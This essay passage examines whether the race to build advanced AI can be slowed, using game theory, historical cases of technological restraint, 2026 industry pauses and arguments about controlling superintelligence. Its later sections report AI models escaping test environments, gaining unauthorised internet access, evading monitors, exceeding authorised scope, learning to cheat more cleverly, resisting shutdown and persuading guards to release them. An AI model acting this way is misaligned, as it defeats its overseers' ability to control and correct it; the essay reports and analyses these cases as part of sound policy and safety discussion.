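Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing no longer dominates. But on those numbers, racing alone and joint restraint tie at 3, so racing is never the worse choice, and a side that even slightly doubts its rival will hold back should still race. Their argument works only if racing alone is clearly worse than joint restraint, as it is in the worked game once r passes 0.2. They say that their exact numbers should carry little weight, and that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory.

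That last point also applies to the worked game, which treats ruin as no worse than being left behind. If ruin is worth −10 instead of 0, racing alone stops being worthwhile once r is above about 7 percent. For someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, holding back makes sense only at a much higher risk. So two people can agree on how likely a disaster is and still disagree about whether to race.

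### How the belief can come true

What each side expects of the other can decide the outcome of an assurance game, though it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma. If r is again 0.4 and each side is 60 percent confident that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 2.4 on average and racing 2.28, so both hold back and get 4. Suppose executives, advisers and journalists on both sides then begin saying that nobody can stop the race, and confidence falls to 50 percent. Holding back is now worth 2.0 and racing 2.1, so both race, with an expected payoff of 1.2 and a 40 percent chance of ruin. The people who called the race unstoppable appear to have been right, although only the two sides' expectations changed.

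This can happen even if a government does not believe the claim. If American officials think Chinese officials believe it, they should expect China to race, and their best response is to race too. Chinese officials who think American officials believe it will race for the same reason.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply this reasoning to real countries. A country that races gives its rivals a reason to fear domination, and may wrongly convince them that joint restraint is impossible. They therefore warn that racing could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many frontier models. Low government investment is weak evidence, however, because private companies can race without government money.

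The evidence about China matters more, since most American arguments for racing refer to it. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's strategy of long-term development. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Public statements and budgets cannot rule out a secret project, and a Chinese company can move faster than official policy suggests. But if these assessments are right, the fourth assumption behind the case for racing is doubtful, though American policy could help make it true.

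*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. This risk was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

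The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. The groups at 60 and 90 percent did not differ significantly in how often they chose unsafe development. The group at 10 percent chose it more often than the other two, but from the second round on that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how the game had gone. Players' general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

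In an analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so in the previous round. The odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the two most detailed statistical models. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on what the players had done in the previous round.

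Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The risk in their game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an uncontrollable machine could ruin both sides. Still, people responded to what their rival was doing, as the assurance game predicts. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent gave them more to lose but did not visibly make them more careful, which challenges the assurance game. If rivals already see a serious danger, showing them that the other side has slowed down may therefore achieve more than telling them the danger is even greater.

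The same mechanism can also encourage restraint. In the experiment, players were more likely to switch to safe development when their opponent had just played safe. A real race lasts for years, so one side can hold back a little, watch what its rival does and then decide whether to hold back more.

### Rivals who see no danger

The worked game assumes that both sides see the same risk, but they may not. A side that believes r is 0.1 expects 4.5 from racing alone, which is more than the 4 it gets from joint restraint. It will race whatever its rival does. A rival that sees the danger clearly and knows the other side will race should race too, since it gets 1.2 by racing and 0 by holding back.

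Suppose an American official thinks that r is 0.4 but does not know what Chinese leaders think. She should race if she thinks there is more than about a 45 percent chance that they do not see the danger, even if she is certain that they would hold back if they did. This objection is serious because estimates of the risk vary widely. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz mention warnings of perhaps a 10 percent chance that civilization will end. Anyone who takes that number as r and values ruin at 0 should race.

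The rival who sees no danger may also be American. In September 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. He said he was not, and that he worried about failing to win. Chinese leaders who do see the danger could reasonably wonder whether the United States would ever hold back.

One unconvinced government can keep a race going, but it may not stay unconvinced. The danger of AI doesn't depend on which country builds it, so Chinese leaders have as much reason as American ones to want an accurate estimate of it. A visible accident could change minds on both sides. So could research that both governments trust, which is one reason to share safety findings even with a competitor.

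### Cheats nobody can catch

A second objection is that a country could promise to hold back and then race in secret. During the Cold War, each superpower could count much of what the other had built. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Better algorithms are also easier to hide than large data centres, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that improvements in algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced AI systems without such centres.

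The incentive to cheat on an agreement depends on which game the two sides are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both are tempted to cheat because racing alone yields 5 and keeping the promise yields only 4. In the assurance game at r = 0.4, cheating yields 3, less than keeping the promise. A government that believes the machine would probably escape its control therefore gains little by building it in secret. Monitoring is still necessary, mainly to catch governments that think the risk is small or that lied about their estimate of it.

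Monitoring also does not need to be perfect. Suppose a side that holds back has a 50 percent chance of discovering a secret race early enough to join on equal terms. It would then get 1.2 instead of 0 in half of the cases where its rival cheats, so the confidence it needs that its rival will also hold back drops from 55 to about 38 percent. With a 90 percent chance of discovering the race in time, it would need only 11 percent. Discovering the race too late to catch up would not help, and rapid self-improvement by AI systems would leave less time to discover it. But Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI could also help countries monitor agreements.

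Instead of trusting each other, countries could threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think one such proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, could slow a race for a while, but only if every major government already believed in the threat. If projects became hard to sabotage by computer, countries would have to threaten missile strikes instead, and one could attack a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a dangerous system there. A scheme meant to prevent loss of control could then start a war, which Rendall and colleagues count among the three main dangers of a race, along with losing to the rival and losing control of the AI.

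### Who gains from calling it unstoppable?

Talk of an AI race may help to start one, so it matters who is talking. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were early in distinguishing the dangers of a race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They assessed the risk that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely, and explored ways of describing the rush to develop AI that would encourage countries to work together. They wrote several years before ChatGPT, when far less money was at stake.

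Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that technology companies have since promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Alexandr Wang, who now calls belief in inevitability "lazy", argued for years that America had to win. These positions are compatible, because a person can want to win a race and still think it could be called off.

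The literary scholar O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, goes further, describing a "manufacture of inevitability". In his account, executives warn of a godlike machine, say that it is coming regardless, and present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. Predictions that AGI is five to twenty years away suit them because that is soon enough to justify huge investments but distant enough to delay accountability. The belief then attracts the resources that make it come true. Investors put in money because AGI seems close, researchers join the companies they expect to shape the future, and governments hesitate to regulate firms they regard as national champions. Other kinds of AI research lose funding and staff.

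O'Sullivan's investors want a share of the profits, unlike the players in the assurance game, who fear a rival power. The investors' money brings the date forward even if nobody is racing out of fear. A government could therefore reassure its rivals completely and still face an industry that moves fast because investors expect it to.

O'Sullivan is persuasive about how expectations attract money, but less so when he says the story has very little to do with scientific consensus. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, most of whom had no company like OpenAI to promote. The experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but they were predicting only AI's abilities, not whether people could control or prevent such AI.

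In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, published in September 2026, Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Barack Obama, writes that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. He adds that the market keeps rising on a belief that everything will somehow work out. Industry and government both say they could not stop even if they wanted to, because of China. Rhodes calls this powerlessness an illusion and lists measures governments could take, such as requiring companies to run standard safety tests before releasing a model and to report worrying incidents. If the government will not act, he wants the companies to agree on a pause or a significant slowdown.

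His complaint exposes a weak step in the argument from rivalry. Competition means that no American company can safely stop alone, but Congress could bind them all with one law, and none would then lose ground to another by obeying it. Only the competition between countries lacks an authority that can bind every competitor. An executive who says his company must keep going because of its American competitors is giving a reason for regulation, even if he presents it as proof that regulation is hopeless.

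### Those who dread it

Many people call AI unstoppable and hate the idea, as Good did late in life, and a critic who looks only at motives will miss them. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who does have a company to promote, wrote in 2026 that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In September he called for a global slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly supported him. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, saying that the leading companies professed deep concern while speeding towards superhuman systems.

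There are reasons to suspect these warnings too. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, argues in *AI Could Be Dangerous* that by predicting mass unemployment, Altman is telling investors the boom is coming whether they like it or not. Kinzinger also finds it convenient that fierce rivals agreed on new rules within a day of Amodei's essay, though he doesn't say that anyone staged it. But if executives are serving themselves both when they say nobody can stop AI and when they ask the government to stop it, we can't use their motives to judge which claim is true. A claim can also be both true and profitable. The case against inevitability has to depend on the incentives and evidence, as it does in the game.

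Some people who dread the outcome still think racing is justified. The essay *China won't win the AI race* reconstructs an argument that racing makes sense if countries cannot coordinate. It calls the argument sloppy and says its proponents leave out how regrettable racing would be and how hard everyone should try to coordinate instead.

We should expect dread from players who think the others will race. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, each side prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so each has reason to ask for a slowdown that binds everyone, as Amodei has done. We therefore can't tell from such a request which game they are in, or whether they would keep an unenforced promise. If it is an assurance game, though, a builder who privately wants to stop but publicly says that nobody can gives competitors a reason to continue.

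## Has a tempting technology ever been held back?

If the race to build AI is an assurance game, restraint is at least possible. Governments and scientists have faced similar choices about weapons, genes and embryos since at least 1899. Some of their agreements collapsed as soon as someone could gain by breaking them, but the taboo on cloning people has lasted almost thirty years.

People arguing about this record often confuse delay, limits and renunciation. A delay postpones a technology, a limit allows only some uses or owners, and renunciation means giving the technology up for good. Someone who says that uncontrollable machines will arrive within ten years has to show that even a delay will fail. Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with a very long delay.

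### Promises without inspectors

In 1899 delegates from 26 governments met at The Hague and adopted three declarations against new weapons. One banned dropping explosives from balloons, another banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas, and the third banned bullets that expand inside the body. None of the declarations provided for inspections.

The balloon ban was set for only five years, because some delegates thought aircraft might become useful once crews could aim. Governments tried to renew it in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped grenades on Ottoman positions in Libya.

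The gas ban failed during the First World War. On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. German officials argued that the declaration covered only shells. Britain responded with its own gas that September, and both sides were soon firing gas shells as well.

Most armies have kept to the ban on expanding bullets, which offer them little advantage over ordinary ones. The ban that lasted was therefore the one on the least important weapon, as we would expect from Dafoe's account of military competition.

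Biological weapons were a stronger temptation, since a small laboratory could in principle make enough to kill as many people as a bomb. But they were slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the attacker's own side. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it too had no inspectors.

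The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

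The American decision shows that a great power can renounce a weapon on its own, although the United States gave up fairly little because it kept its nuclear arsenal. But an arms race can continue in secret for almost two decades under a treaty without inspections, as the Soviet decision shows. Alibek's belief suggests how such a race keeps going when one side has already stopped.

### Counting uranium

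Governments had more reason to want nuclear weapons, which can deter even a much stronger enemy. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear energy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras. Their work is easier because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country usually needs large, specialised plants to make either.

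The system has failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built weapons. North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, after which the agency sought wider powers to inspect sites that governments had not declared. South Africa, by contrast, built six bombs and then dismantled them. Inspections were not the only reason for the successes, since Germany, Japan and South Korea had an American promise of protection and so had less need for a bomb.

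The treaty has mostly limited who owns nuclear weapons. It did not stop the existing owners from building more, and the world's stockpile reached roughly 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. A similar treaty for superintelligence might restrict it to a few approved countries, but that would not keep it under human control if those countries could not control it.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because once a technology exists, people know how to make it and can see its benefits. If that is right, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was the harder task, and governments still kept the number of nuclear states far below what Kennedy feared. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so for now governments face the easier task of preventing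 its invention.

### Scientists who stopped themselves

Biologists postponed some genetic experiments before any government told them to. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

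The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that matched laboratory precautions to the estimated danger, though they kept the riskiest experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology research, issued formal guidelines in 1976. Local committees reviewed experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its federal grants. Private companies did not have to follow the rules but generally said they would. When the feared accidents did not happen, officials began loosening the rules in the late 1970s. Human insulin, the first medicine made with the technology, went on sale in 1982.

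Asilomar was therefore a short delay followed by limits. The delay did researchers little harm, because the field was small and had no products to sell. They also expected to resume soon, which made the ban easier to obey.

Human reproductive cloning comes closer to renunciation. It became a practical possibility in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, a clone of an adult ewe. Cloning might give a genetically related child to people who cannot have one otherwise, and a clinic could do it without a large factory. Dozens of countries outlawed it. The US Congress never passed a general ban, but American researchers have mostly avoided it too. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof, and nobody has confirmed a human clone since.

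Technical difficulty helped hold back human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a doctor cloning humans with that success rate would expect miscarriages and sick babies. But Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, and there was still no rush to clone humans. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. But cloning would take decades to give a country an edge, as Barnett and colleagues noted, while a new AI model can help its owner within weeks.

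At least one scientist gave in to the temptation to edit the genes of human embryos, breaking a taboo against making changes that pass to later generations. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. A Chinese court found that He and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison.

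The ethics review that should have stopped He Jiankui from editing embryos failed, and he was punished only after the babies were born. The punishment may still have discouraged others, since no one has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo. That restraint looks less secure than it did, because by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on edited embryos.

### How much temptation can people resist?

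Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, thinks people exaggerate how strongly economic forces push technology forward. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium, she says, killed 500,000 people a year. She also cites penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a related argument against inevitability in the *Guardian* in July 2025.

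Penicillin shows that people can leave a very valuable discovery undeveloped for a decade. It is weaker evidence about a technology that the world's richest companies are already spending vast sums to develop.

Another of Grace's arguments applies better to AI. She says that a machine that would ruin its builder is as useless to that builder as one nobody would want, and that there is no deep economic pressure to build it. People might still build it by mistake. Like Borretti's point about the lost prize, this argument restrains only those who believe they would lose control.

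AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The best-studied are these:

- **Cooling the planet.** Aircraft could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country could gain tens of billions by itself. Most climate scientists oppose the research, which makes it hard to fund, and campaigners have fought particular experiments.
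- **Nuclear power.** Many countries have blocked or discouraged it since the 1960s. AI Impacts puts the value forgone at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- **Deliberate infection in vaccine trials.** Researchers could have infected volunteers with Covid-19 to test vaccines sooner. Ethics committees have long made such trials rare.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards refusal. Companies obey them partly because a firm that secretly infected volunteers would become an outcast. Holding a technology back can also keep it expensive, which holds it back further. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed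 construction from about 1970. With fewer plants, engineers learned less, and nuclear power stayed expensive.

The group says its biggest reason for doubt is that the people who could have used these technologies might not have kept the benefits. If so, society gave up trillions, but no single company or government had to refuse anything like that much. A vaccine maker, for example, does not get paid for every life it saves by moving a month faster, whereas companies that sell AI collect the revenue themselves. The researchers also looked specifically for cases of restraint, so their list shows that it happens but not how often it fails.

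Holding a technology back can also be a mistake. AI Impacts estimates that earlier trials could have saved many thousands of lives during the pandemic, and it regards present nuclear safety rules as badly misguided. But the harm is part of what makes these decisions evidence that people can resist a tempting technology, because they held back despite it.

The pandemic tested what happens when rivals do not hold back. Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did. AI Impacts says their vaccines worked less well because the best medical research was in the West, so the countries that moved first did not win. The main Chinese vaccines did work less well, but the published trial of Russia's Sputnik V reported 91.6 percent efficacy, based on data that outside scientists questioned.

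### Which of these cases does AI resemble?

The table compares frontier AI with the older cases on the features that seem to have mattered. The ratings are rough judgements about the period when people were deciding whether to hold back.

| Technology | Profit for the builder | Military value | Visibility of the work | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Low | High | Low | High |
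| Biological weapons | Low | Uncertain | Low | High |
| Nuclear weapons | Low | Very high | High | Low |
| Recombinant DNA | High, but years away | Low | Low | High |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Modest | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | High for training, lower for use | High once someone has the model |

No earlier case combined commercial profit with military value as AI does. Armies wanted poison gas, but no industry depended on selling it to the public. Recombinant DNA was attractive to drug companies, but generals did not think it would decide a war. A comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later. Nuclear plants take far longer to recover theirs, so politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than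 on nuclear power.

The large sites are the best reason for hope. Companies train frontier models in data centres full of specialised chips, which they buy from very few suppliers. A government could count those chips roughly as inspectors count uranium, but it would be harder to tell what the chips were being used for. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant is recognisable when half-built, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would therefore need to be able to check what the computers are doing.

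Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can copy them like any other file. Running a copy takes much less computing power than training the original. Uranium cannot be copied, so a thief who steals enough for one bomb can make only one.

The most difficult difference between AI and these earlier technologies is how much failure the world can tolerate. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice the waste of one, so halving their number helps. He Jiankui's experiment seriously wronged three children, but it did not spread. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case rules as successful as those for nuclear power would still be inadequate. Preventing even one uncontrollable machine would take almost perfect compliance, which no case above achieved for long, except perhaps cloning. But an imperfect delay can still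 help a lot if the goal is to gain time for safety research. Grace complains that people forget this and treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

The first big attempt to pause frontier AI failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to step in if the companies refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading company stopped, no government stepped in, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter was addressed to companies that had just found a product hundreds of millions of people wanted, while Berg's had gone to a small profession that depended on public money.

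Anthropic also made a conditional promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The company dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, it would no longer pause on those grounds if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy therefore gives the least protection when rivals are close, the situation that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous.

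Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then asked the US government to have tools ready to slow AI if that became necessary. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Unlike Berg's group, the signatories did not announce that they would stop work themselves.

In August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). For a few weeks the industry seemed to slow. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison is flawed, because drivers follow a binding rule, while the AI companies had no formal agreement.

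Dario Amodei asked for a slowdown in AI development on September 12 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. In that respect it is weaker than the rules that followed Asilomar, which the National Institutes of Health could enforce by withdrawing grants.

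### What the companies stopped

In 2026 the companies did more than sign statements. The lengths of OpenAI's pauses come from its own accounts. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the length of the August pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement on the September one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software engineer, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) report the Anthropic figures, which come from Amodei.

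| Company | What it held back in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced in August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to October 1 |
| Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

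All four are delays. OpenAI also shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Shelving the release keeps the model from the public, but OpenAI still has it, and the July attack on Hugging Face came from agents OpenAI was running internally.

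OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company ended the pause on October 1 and announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI told The Tribune's news agency that the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. It repaired those flaws before resuming. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

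The eleven-day pause had some value because it was long enough to find and fix real weaknesses, but outsiders could not confirm the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found further vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

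Companies kept releasing products while executives spoke of slowing down. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed on November 9. In a second essay on November 30, Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. He wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay, that Anthropic wanted stronger security and alignment first, and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, according to UA.News, but smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

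The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The blog Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the model is ready. Its author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, filed on October 26, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That is sensible, since securities law gives outsiders some reason to trust that a delay happened, although it was not written to establish whether the delay made the next model safer.

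### What would make a pause binding

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would slow recursive self-improvement. The difference is what we would expect in an assurance game, since Anthropic accepts a short wait alone and says it would accept one four to six times as long if its competitors had to do the same.

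In his second essay, Amodei also calls for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to halt training or block a release. These measures would provide the inspectors that the Hague declarations and the Biological Weapons Convention lacked, at least within the United States. For other countries, he supports bills on chip exports, including one requiring closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad. Of the companies' proposals that day, chip tracking is the most similar to nuclear inspection, although it follows where chips go and not how they are used. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

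David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed cost of audits but the makers of small custom models cannot. This is a good reason to exempt small models, though Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, notes that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. It is a weaker reason to exempt the largest models, because regulators could inspect those without auditing every small one, as nuclear inspectors can watch every enrichment plant without licensing every hospital X-ray machine.

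Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan found no new laws and no real enforcement. Congress may still act, and The Business Times thinks large Democratic gains in the November elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. Even the full programme would delay and limit frontier AI without giving it up. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new frontier models altogether, but neither company has agreed.

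## Can people keep control of machines far more capable than they are?

A pause is much more useful if researchers can use the time to learn how to control the next machine. Some researchers think people would lose control of any machine far more capable than themselves, however long they prepared. Others think people could stay in control by limiting how far machines get ahead of them. OpenAI proposed such limits on November 30, 2026.

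### What control would require

Anthony Aguirre makes the case against control in *Control Inversion*. He sets five conditions for meaningful human control. Suppose an AI system ran a country's electricity grid. Its operators would control it if they had all of these:

- Comprehensibility: they can find out what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: they can change what it aims for, for example from the cheapest power to the fewest blackouts.
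- Behavioural boundaries: they can forbid certain actions, such as cutting off hospitals, and the system keeps to the ban.
- Decision override: they can reverse a particular decision, such as closing a power station.
- Emergency shutdown: they can switch the system off quickly.

Losing one of these weakens the others. Operators who do not understand the system cannot tell which decisions to reverse, and an off switch is of little use if nobody can run the grid without the system. Aguirre thinks this level of control over superintelligence is "essentially unattainable". His reasons are the conflict between people and the machine, the difference in speed and complexity between them, and the conditions in which companies are building AI.

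### A contest with a stronger opponent

Aguirre regards control as adversarial by nature because it limits what a system can do. A machine could resist control without hating anyone. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it cannot reach the goal once switched off. Aguirre expects people to lose to a faster, more strategic and more capable opponent, whatever constraints they impose at the start.

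He points to AI systems that have already deceived people, sought power, resisted shutdown or pretended to share their developers' aims. The July attack on Hugging Face offers some support for his view. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He adds that when developers penalise cheating in training, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

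Aguirre's weakest claim here is that the initial constraints make no difference. A strong chess program beats any human from the normal starting position, but a decent club player can beat it if the program starts with only a king and pawns. People need a larger handicap the more capable the machine is, which is a reason to keep the difference small. Chess also makes the problem look easier than it is, because a chess program cannot persuade its opponent to give up the handicap, as a far more capable machine might.

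In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky explored whether an AI could talk a person into releasing it, according to the website Museum of Synthetic Voices. He played an AI locked in a box, while another person played a guard who could let it out, and the two talked by text. His first two opponents were confident they would refuse, but both released him. He kept the conversations secret and later lost two of three games played for money. The games are poor evidence about machines, but they suggest that persuading the guards can be a confined system's easiest way out.

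### When a loyal machine is too fast

According to Aguirre, even perfect alignment would not keep people in control. He compares them to a chief executive whose rapidly growing company runs fifty times faster than she does. While she spends an hour reading a report, more than two days pass for her staff. During her four-week holiday, nearly four years pass. Her answers arrive after the questions have changed, and even loyal employees may start deciding without her because waiting harms the company. She can still overrule anyone, but she seldom knows what they have decided. Wiener worried that an operator might learn too late that a machine needed stopping, and the executive has the same problem with nearly every decision.

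Control theory, the study of how to regulate systems, supports part of this argument. Suppose a machine can create 1,000 situations and its supervisors have only 10 responses. If the same response produces a different result in each situation, then under the "law of requisite variety", which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956, even perfect supervisors cannot narrow the results to fewer than 100. An off switch escapes this limit because it ends every situation in the same way. People might therefore be able to stop a machine long after they can no longer steer it, provided the switch still works.

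People already limit some systems that are too fast for them to supervise directly. Trading programs buy and sell shares in millionths of a second, too fast for a supervisor to follow each trade. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 percent, except near the end of the day. This works because the exchanges know which number to watch and the trading programs do not run the exchanges. A superintelligence might do harm that nobody had thought to measure, or gain access to the mechanism that was supposed to stop it.

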